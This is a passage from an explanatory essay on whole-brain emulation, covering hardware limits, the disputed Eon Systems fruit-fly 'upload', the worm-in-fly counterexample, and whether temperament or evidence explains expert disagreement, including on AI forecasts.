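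Earlier work shows that a model can match some measurements and still be wrong. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute built a model of about 230,000 neurons from the mouse's visual cortex and adjusted it until its firing matched recordings. In 2023 another study found that the model did not reproduce the pattern of electric currents flowing through the layers of the cortex. To correct this, the researchers had to change the connection strengths and add signals returning from other regions. The Blue Brain Project, which simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, placed synapses wherever simulated branches came close enough together and then removed most of them to match measured densities. Critics pointed out that many different sets of connections could produce the same overall activity.

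This problem is worse for the human brain. Lu and colleagues ran a network of 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, about half the lowest common estimate of the number of synapses in a real brain. They took its wiring from scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, averaging roughly two million neurons each. They then adjusted the network until its activity resembled a person's brain scans, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. Scans this coarse can't show whether any single neuron is behaving correctly. Zanichelli and colleagues regard work at this scale mainly as a test of whether computers can run such large networks.

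### Data, memory and traffic between chips

Lu and colleagues used 14,012 graphics processors, and the simulation still ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. The shortage was probably not one of arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s to simulate, depending on the level of detail, and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. For 70 million neurons, this comes to

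speed: 2×10^13 to 3×10^14 FLOP/s

memory: 1 to 2 terabytes

By one estimate, a single leading chip of 2025 was fast enough to run the network, but its 288 gigabytes of memory could not hold it. The network must therefore be spread over four to eight chips. When a neuron fires, its spike may have to reach thousands of other neurons, many of them on other chips, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

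The gap between how fast chips compute and how fast they move data is widening. Every two years over the past two decades, the peak speed of hardware has tripled, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed at which they exchange data by 1.4. At those rates, chips become 243 times faster at arithmetic in ten years, but only about 10 times faster at reading memory and 5 times faster at exchanging data. The supercomputer El Capitan has 42,400 times the computing power of the Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

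If a human neuron took as much computation and memory to simulate as a mouse neuron, simulating a human brain would need 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, near the top of the range Carlsmith reached by counting synapses, and one to three petabytes of memory. El Capitan's specifications exceed both requirements. But these figures are for fairly simple models that leave out long-term learning, so the simulated brain could not form new memories. Adding finer detail would raise the requirements, as Sandberg and Bostrom's levels show. Updating each synapse only when a spike arrives, as Carlsmith assumed, would lower them, but by less when many neurons are firing at once.

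Models of smaller animals' brains run on ordinary computers and mainly lack data. Researchers rarely have a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal, and the maps seldom show which receptors a synapse has. Many different settings of a model often fit passive recordings equally well, so researchers also need experiments in which they activate or silence particular cells.

Researchers cannot record every neuron in larger brains, because tissue scatters light and microscopes can resolve single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning in small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then applying those rules to mice and people. There is some evidence that this can work, since Holler and colleagues (2021) found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in slices of mouse cortex. Nobody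 knows whether rules learned from a fly would hold in a mammal.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported an estimate that full emulations of the zebrafish and fly brains could be three to eight years away. It put a human emulation probably a few decades away, requiring something like an entire data centre. Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues typically expected even a worm emulation to take longer than the Institute's estimate for the fish and fly.

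### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walked around a sandpit, cleaned itself and ate, next to a display of flickering neurons. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of over 125,000 neurons to the fly's virtual body. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

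The system ran in a loop, which Preserving Hope sets out:

1. Something happens in the virtual world. For example, a leg touches sugar or dust settles on the antennae. This activates certain sensory neurons in Shiu and colleagues' brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few hand-picked neurons, of the kind that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts it into instructions such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom".
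4. Controllers that other researchers had already trained to walk and groom carry out the instruction with a simulated body called NeuroMechFly. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The brain model therefore selected among a handful of behaviours, and the controllers moved the legs. In a living fly, thousands of neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into steps, but Eon's system did not include these neurons. Preserving Hope argues that a short script could replace the connectome with much the same result, making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body trained to balance will turn even a badly timed signal into a step, which hides the brain model's mistakes. The flickering neurons, whose activity Eon later called "somewhat decorative",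 came from Lappalainen and colleagues' separate model of the visual system.

A virtual fly can also move convincingly without a map of a real fly's brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies.

Eon was more cautious in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Preserving Hope reports that the company also acknowledged choosing some of the links between brain and body rather arbitrarily. Eon warned readers not to take the fly as proof that wiring alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour. Far fewer people will have read this account than saw the video, and Human Progress described the behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit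 dynamics".

Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in different levels. Preserving Hope objected that by this standard every model based on a wiring diagram would count as a partial upload, including the one Eon had borrowed. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a shareholder, conceded more. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he said it was fair to say the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". The word "upload" suggests that something of the original animal survived. But Shiu and colleagues had given every synapse in the brain the same strength, so their model lost anything the fly had learned through changes in synapse strength.

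### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, neuroscientists at the University of Washington released a deliberately absurd model. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (*The digital sphinx*, 2026) connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and made the body walk. They had begun the project the previous December. Eon had once approached Bingni Brunton and her colleague John Tuthill about working together, but they did not end up collaborating.

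The fly's body had 148 sensors that reported the angles and movements of its legs and body. Brunton and colleagues mixed these signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. The worm's network kept the connections from its real wiring diagram. An artificial network called a decoder read the activity of the worm's motor neurons and set the forces at 42 points on the fly's six legs. The researchers trained only the decoder, by trial and error, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies.

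The fly walked very realistically, with natural joint angles and well-coordinated legs, even though worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Only the decoder was trained, and the worm's network just had to supply activity varied enough for the decoder to use. This counterexample shows that lifelike behaviour is no evidence that the brain model behind it is right.

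The experiment shows that a video of a walking fly could not have settled whether Eon's brain model was right, but it does not show that the model was wrong. Shiu and colleagues had tested the model against real flies before Eon used it, and Eon had connected it to the body differently.

The journal *eLife* published the paper in August 2026 with comments from three reviewers, who accepted its main point but wanted more tests. Brunton and colleagues had written that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's, but they had not tried one. One reviewer pointed out that worms crawl by rhythmic wriggling, so their circuits might have contributed a useful rhythm. Another suspected that a worm's network would be harder to use for steering a fly by sight. If either is right, a worm's network may work less well for other fly behaviours, but its rhythm would still not show how a fly's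 brain works.

### What a convincing test would include

One reviewer asked Brunton and colleagues how they could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they had not known it from the start. One way would be to compare the simulated worm neurons with recordings from real worms. A good model should predict activity that its builders did not use to fit it, preferably in situations that the fitting data did not cover. In a real fly, a patch of activity moves around part of the brain and tracks which way the animal is facing, and researchers could check whether a fly model has the same patch. Sandberg and Bostrom reasonably suggested that a model's errors should be no larger than the differences between repeated recordings of the same brain.

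Good predictions are not enough, because they may reflect only which neurons tend to fire together, as with Lynn's models. Researchers can test for this by silencing or activating the same neurons in the model and in the animal, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding and grooming. Even a model trained on such experiments may be only partly right about the neurons inside. Cowley and colleagues (2024) silenced 23 types of visual neuron in male flies, one type at a time, and trained a network to reproduce how the males courted females in each case. The correlation between the network's units and the real neurons was only 0.35.

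Researchers can also test whether the wiring diagram contributes anything by shuffling the connections, or replacing them with random ones, and training the new network in the same way. If the new network does equally well, the original result is not evidence about the brain. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network linked to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to check. Lappalainen and colleagues had tested altered wiring, which is one reason to take their model of the visual system more seriously.

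Copying a particular animal is harder than building a typical member of its species, because the copy must also keep what that animal has learned. One test would be to teach a fly to avoid a certain smell, map its brain and see whether the emulation avoids the smell too. A model that gives every synapse the same strength would probably fail unless the training had also changed the number of synapses.

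## Whether temperament explains the division

People who know the same experiments on worms, flies and mice still expect very different things from brain models, perhaps because some are hopeful by nature and others doubtful. William James, an American psychologist and philosopher, similarly argued in the first lecture of *Pragmatism* (1907) that the history of philosophy is largely "a certain clash of human temperaments".

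James said that philosophers try to set their temperament aside when they argue and offer only impersonal reasons, because nobody accepts temperament as a reason. Yet it biases them more strongly than any reason they give, so "the potentest of all our premises is never mentioned". He thought that philosophers want a universe that suits their temperament and believe any account that describes one. They also feel that people of the opposite temperament are out of touch with the world, and privately think them incompetent, even when those people argue better.

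William James called the two temperaments tender-minded and tough-minded. In his account, tender-minded people go by principles and tend to be optimistic, religious and sure of their opinions. Tough-minded people go by facts and tend to be materialistic, pessimistic and sceptical. They consider the tender-minded sentimental, while tender-minded people consider them callous.

These types only partly fit the debate about the brain. Kurzweil argues from principles, as the tender-minded do, when he infers from the short length of the genome that the brain's design is simple. Lichtman wants neuroscientists to describe the brain before they theorise about it, so he starts from facts like the tough-minded. But James listed optimism as a tender-minded trait and materialism as a tough-minded one, and people who expect a computer to reproduce a brain usually have both. Landgrebe and Smith are strict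 materialists, yet they argue from general principles to a pessimistic conclusion.

James admitted that he had chosen the types partly for convenience. He thought that most people have a moderate mixture of both temperaments, and that many of them follow the fashion or adopt the beliefs of the most impressive philosopher nearby. He made his strong claim only about thinkers with a very marked temperament, such as Plato and Hegel. That claim may therefore describe the people who lead a school of thought better than the people who join it.

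### How each side explains the other

Turing suspected that some people rejected thinking machines because they liked to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. In his 1950 paper, he wrote that this feeling was probably strong in intellectuals, who value thinking more highly than others do, and that they needed consolation more than a refutation. James had described a similar discomfort, saying that a hundred and fifty years of scientific progress had seemed to many people to mean "the diminution of man's importance".

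Pessimists have their own explanations of the optimists. In his retrospective on Cotra's forecast, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten lists the motives that critics regularly attribute to people who forecast human-level AI. Some critics say that forecasters want to build hype or scare people, or that they choose an early date because they hope to live forever. Others say that forecasters choose a late date so that nobody can check it. Alexander considers all of these bad critiques. The accusations about dates also show how easily a critic can find a motive, whether the forecast is early or late.

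The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls a similar reaction to his March 2025 article arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company bosses' hype. That July, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress by AI in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", but AI systems have since solved hundreds of open problems.

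Some of the suspected motives are real. Eon Systems had a commercial reason to tell the public that it had uploaded a fly. One of the three researchers who surveyed neuroscientists about memory works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports research on preserving people after death. Such preservation is more attractive if the brain keeps its memories.

### Why the origin of a belief does not settle its truth

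Judging a claim true or false by how someone came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. Someone who hopes to live forever may still be right about how much detail a model of a neuron needs, and someone who is proud of being human may still be right that nobody will ever build a working model of the brain. James did not think temperament gave anyone authority in an argument.

Eon's critics showed how little of the fly's movement came from the brain model, so they did not need to discuss the company's motives. An objection based only on its commercial interest would have applied equally to a company that really had uploaded a fly.

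The origin of a belief does matter when people rely on someone's word. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is correct whenever the temperature is 20, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. If a neuroscientist would have given the same answer whatever the experiments had found, that answer is not evidence about the brain. Temperament could therefore weaken appeals to expert opinion, and many of the figures here are expert judgements. It doesn't weaken an argument that other people can check, such as Carlsmith's calculation from the brain's energy supply.

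Suspecting a motive is a good reason to check how someone got a result. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published the full text of their survey, so anyone can look for slanted questions. Their invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, not brain preservation or emulation, so people with strong feelings about those subjects had no special reason to reply. These facts are a better guide to the survey's reliability than its author's employer.

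Guesses about motives can also get the direction of a bias wrong. One commenter on Alexander's post at Astral Codex Ten had long suspected that forecasters predicted human-level AI too early because they wanted to live to see it. The commenter now thinks the bias ran the other way, since Cotra's date looks too late. The commenter had repeatedly found that adjusting forecasts for their authors' supposed motives was easy to justify but misleading.

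### How people can disagree without differing in temperament

Some opponents are answering different questions, for example because they mean different things by "understanding". Surveys have the same problem. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report that some respondents were unsure what counts as an "emulation", or how to read "primarily" in a statement about where the brain stores memories.

The answers also depended on what data respondents were told to assume. Respondents gave a median probability of 40% that researchers could in theory emulate a particular animal from its preserved brain, using only recordings from other members of its species. The median rose to 62% when respondents could assume that researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells. Two scientists could therefore give different figures because they had different experiments in mind.

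People also disagree about who has to prove what. Carlsmith's experts were divided over whether simple or detailed models needed the stronger evidence. If the evidence is weak, both groups can keep their starting assumption without ignoring any of it. Alexander describes how many critics showed that Cotra's model might be wrong, then mistakenly treated that uncertainty as support for their own belief that nothing unusual would happen. But a forecast can also be wrong because it is too late, as hers now seems to be. Similarly, showing that Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is uncertain does not show that the brain needs more.

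The two sides also compare the brain with different things, and each comparison leads to a different expectation:

| Comparison | What happened | What people infer about the brain | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genome project | Sequencing accelerated, and the project ended in 2003, ahead of schedule, though the hardest 8% or so of the genome took until 2022 | Brain science will accelerate and finish on schedule | A working model needs more than a map |
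| Flight | Engineers built aeroplanes without copying birds | Machines can match the brain's abilities before anyone understands it | An aeroplane does not help anyone emulate a particular bird |
| The weather | Physicists know the equations but cannot forecast a month ahead | People may learn the brain's principles and still fail to predict it | A model can behave like a brain without predicting what one brain will do |

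Each comparison fits some part of the problem. Mapping connections resembles genome sequencing in that both have become much cheaper, but researchers have no equally cheap way to find out what each connection does. So a researcher who thinks mainly about maps will find the genome project a natural comparison, while one who thinks mainly about activity may not. That difference could come entirely from their work rather than their temperament.

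### The same evidence and different starting points

Even people who agree on the question and the evidence can still disagree widely. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 90% equals odds of 9 to 1. To account for new evidence, a person multiplies the odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

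Suppose an optimist thinks it 90% likely that models of a certain kind can reproduce a fly's behaviour, and a pessimist thinks it 10% likely. Both then learn of an experiment whose result is three times likelier if the optimist is right:

Optimist: 9 to 1 becomes 27 to 1, or about 96%

Pessimist: 1 to 9 becomes 3 to 9, or 25%

Neither has made a mistake, and both have moved towards the optimist's view. But they are still 71 percentage points apart, and an observer might easily think the pessimist is stubborn. To reach 90%, the pessimist has to move from starting odds of 1:9 to odds of 9:1, which takes evidence 81 times as likely if the optimist is right as if the pessimist is. Four independent experiments as strong as the one above would provide that, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The optimist would by then be more than 99.8% sure. Four tests of the same feeding circuit would be weaker evidence,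 because all four could succeed if that circuit is unusually simple.

The gap can last longer if people disagree about how strong the evidence is. Someone who gave the brain model a 10% chance of being right, and thought a video of a walking virtual fly was ten times likelier if it was, would raise that chance to 53% on seeing the video. But Brunton and colleagues made a fly's body walk with a worm's nervous system, which suggests that such a video is about as likely when the brain model is wrong. If so, the video should barely change anyone's estimate, and a pessimist was right to ignore it.

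The 90% and the 10% could come from temperament, but they could also come from experience, and the calculation does not show which. A scientist who has spent years recording from dendrites has seen many simple models fail, while an engineer who trains neural networks has seen many succeed.

### Personality and profession

If temperament decides which side people take, their personality should predict their views better than their training or field does. Nobody seems to have tested this for views on modelling the brain. Of the available studies, only the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked directly about this, and it recorded respondents' professions but not their personalities.

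Profession explained little in that survey. Laboratory scientists and theorists gave similar answers about whether a preserved brain would retain readable memories. Researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, gave a median probability of 30%, against 50% for people who had presented work at a conference on computational neuroscience. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 33 engram researchers replied, so the survey could have missed a real difference. Older respondents tended to give lower probabilities (a correlation of −0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the ranking of answers). Age could matter because older scientists have seen more promises fail, or because they trained with different methods.

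These results are consistent with an effect of temperament, but also with an effect of anything else the survey did not measure. The pattern of answers gives some reason to doubt that temperament explains much. If most people have a moderate mixture of temperaments, as James thought, and temperament determined their answers, the answers should form one broad peak in the middle. Instead they had peaks near 10% and 75%, which looks more like a disagreement over a yes-or-no question. That question could be whether the brain's stable structure holds memories on its own, since 46.5% of respondents said that reading a memory might also require measurements of changing neural activity.

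The hope of living forever is not a good explanation either. The median respondent put the chance of a human emulation at 10% by 2075, 50% by 2125 and 90% by 2200. Few respondents can expect to be alive in 2125, although the wait might not matter to someone who planned to have their brain preserved.

Sulik, Rim and colleagues (2025) measured scientists' traits in *Differences in psychologists’ cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*. They asked 7,973 psychologists for their views on 16 disputed themes, including whether computers are a useful analogy for the mind. Psychologists who said they were more comfortable with ambiguity were less willing to accept the analogy. The correlation was small, at 0.13 where 1 would be perfect, so it accounts for less than 2% of the variation. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 54% of the more tolerant half would be in the half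 that most doubted the analogy, compared with 46% of the less tolerant half. This bears on the brain question only indirectly, because someone can reject the analogy and still expect a computer to simulate neurons.

Researchers' fields predicted their views better than temperament did. Sulik and colleagues asked whether biological mechanisms are the key to understanding behaviour. With other factors held constant, cognitive neuroscientists scored 0.59 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) higher on this question than other psychologists did. A difference of one standard deviation in tolerance of ambiguity was associated with a difference of only about 0.1 in the score. Across all 16 themes, similar traits predicted similar views about half as strongly as similar research methods did.

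This may understate the role of temperament, because students choose their laboratories partly to suit themselves. If people who dislike ambiguity become modellers, some of the influence of temperament will look like an influence of profession. The low response rate of about 3% is another reason for caution. Sulik and colleagues also mention earlier research in which cognitive scientists who argued over the role of mental images tended to take the side that matched how vivid their own images were. But people with vivid images have different evidence from people with none, so even this is not simply a matter of attitude.

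James had philosophers in mind, and David Yaden and Derek Anderson tested his idea on 314 of them in *The psychology of philosophy* (2021). They compared the philosophers' answers to 30 philosophical questions with their personality, well-being, politics and life experiences. James's types suggest that agreeable, conscientious and happy philosophers should be more likely to believe in God, free will and a mind that is not physical. A single score combining these beliefs and a few related ones had almost no correlation with agreeableness (0.07), conscientiousness (0.06) or satisfaction with life (−0.03). After Yaden and Anderson corrected for the large number of comparisons, none of the five standard personality traits predicted any of the philosophical views.

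Life experiences and interests were better predictors. Philosophers who reported a profound religious experience were much less likely to think the mind is physical (−0.45), and those who liked working with numerical information were somewhat more likely to think so (0.20). These are correlations, so the belief may have led to the experience or interest rather than the reverse.

The study can't rule out small effects of personality. With 314 people and such a strict correction, only correlations of about 0.19 or more counted as significant, so one as weak as Sulik and colleagues found would have been missed. The personality test also had only two questions for each trait. In a later essay, *The prejudices of philosophers*, Yaden and Anderson write that they do not doubt that philosophers reach their views mostly by weighing the merits of arguments.

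Yaden and Anderson's results are also only indirect evidence about the brain, because someone can believe that the mind is physical and still doubt that people can model it. The same is true of *Great Minds do not Think Alike* (2023), which describes two studies of 1,299 people, including philosophers. The participants took a test of reflective thinking, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? (The answer is 5 minutes, not 100.) Scores on the test correlated with several philosophical views, but most of the correlations disappeared once the analysis controlled for factors such as skill with numbers and a preference for open-minded thinking.

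### Whether views move with evidence

If people divide because of temperament, showing them the same evidence and arguments should make little difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project for which the Institute recruited 22 people in April and May 2023. They disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity, and the Institute asked them to work out together why. The worried participants were specialists, and the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

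The two groups did not converge. The worried group put the probability that AI would cause extinction or an irreversible collapse of humanity by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. By the same rule as before, moving someone from 0.12% to 20% takes evidence about 200 times likelier if the worried group is right than if the sceptics are. The participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best they found to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

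This looks like stubbornness, but we would also expect it from people who start far apart and agree that little of the decisive evidence will arrive soon. According to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), the researchers traced the disagreement mainly to expectations about the distant future and to views about which side has the burden of proof. The medians were much closer when the Institute asked about several kinds of severe harm over the next thousand years, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The study had few participants and was about AI, so it shows how a disagreement can survive a long discussion, not why people disagree about the brain.

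Forecasts of AI progress offer another indirect test. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. These leaders had the most obvious motive to exaggerate, but anyone who had discounted their forecasts for that reason would have ended up further from the truth.

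Some of the errors were very large. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, 28 years earlier. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but in August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

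If temperament explained the errors, hopeful people should have been too early and doubtful people too late. Instead, most groups erred in the same direction, which suggests that they shared a mistake in reasoning. Todd attributes his own errors to two such mistakes. He did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

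Todd was judging a debate in which he had taken a side, and forecasters have sometimes done better than his account suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters did underestimate AI on two other tests, as Todd describes. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where AI reached 72.6%, and their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

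People who follow AI closely change their minds. Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of about 2050, but Alexander notes that by 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040. AI forecasters get clear results within months, which makes it hard for them to keep a mistaken view. Neuroscientists may wait decades to learn whether a kind of brain model works, so a mistaken view about the brain can last much longer, whatever its holder's temperament.

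There is some sign that opinion about the brain is changing too. The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that most scientists had long regarded a digital human brain as science fiction but now think it a matter of "when, not if". It credited better microscopes, cheaper wiring maps and faster computers. But it cited no poll, and it takes part in the research. The survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues fits the claim about what scientists think now, since only 10.3% of respondents put the chance of a human emulation ever existing below 10%. But it was the first formal survey of its kind, so it can't show whether opinion has changed. Repeating the survey after someone has emulated a fly, or failed to, would be a much better test.

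### Where temperament plausibly enters

Temperament can matter most where the evidence allows a wide range of estimates and someone still has to choose a figure. Turing, for example, simply favoured the lower estimates of the brain's storage. Carlsmith's range is also wide, and he suspected that the experts he consulted leaned towards low figures. A general taste for simplicity or for detail could well decide which figure a person chooses. Training could have the same effect, and no study so far has separated the two.

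People also have to decide how long to wait before they treat a failure as final. Forty years after the 1986 map of the worm's connections, for example, no simulated worm fully matches a real one. How much this should worry an optimist depends on how soon the optimist expected success. Suppose someone was 90% sure in 1986 that people could do it, and thought that, if so, they had a 10% chance of succeeding each year. The probability of forty failures in a row would then be

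0.9^40 = 1.5%

if the task is possible, and 100% if it is not. The odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 0.13 to 1, so this person should now be only 12% sure. Someone who expected a 2% chance each year would find forty failures unsurprising, because their probability is

0.98^40 = 45%

This person should still be 80% sure. Both people started at 90% and saw the same forty years of failure. They differ only in how patient they were at the start, and in 1986 nobody had good evidence about the right annual figure. A hopeful person can also become more patient afterwards, by deciding that the real attempt began only when researchers could record from most of the worm's neurons. That may be a fair correction, because a map without recordings was probably never enough, but it may also be an excuse, and it is hard for others to tell which.

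They are easier to tell apart if people say in advance how long they will wait. The Allen Institute's reported estimate for full emulations of the zebrafish and fly brains, for example, ends in 2034. If nobody has built either by then, people who accepted the estimate should become less confident in emulation, and if someone has, people who dismissed it should become more confident. Anyone whose confidence doesn't change will need to give a reason they could have given beforehand.
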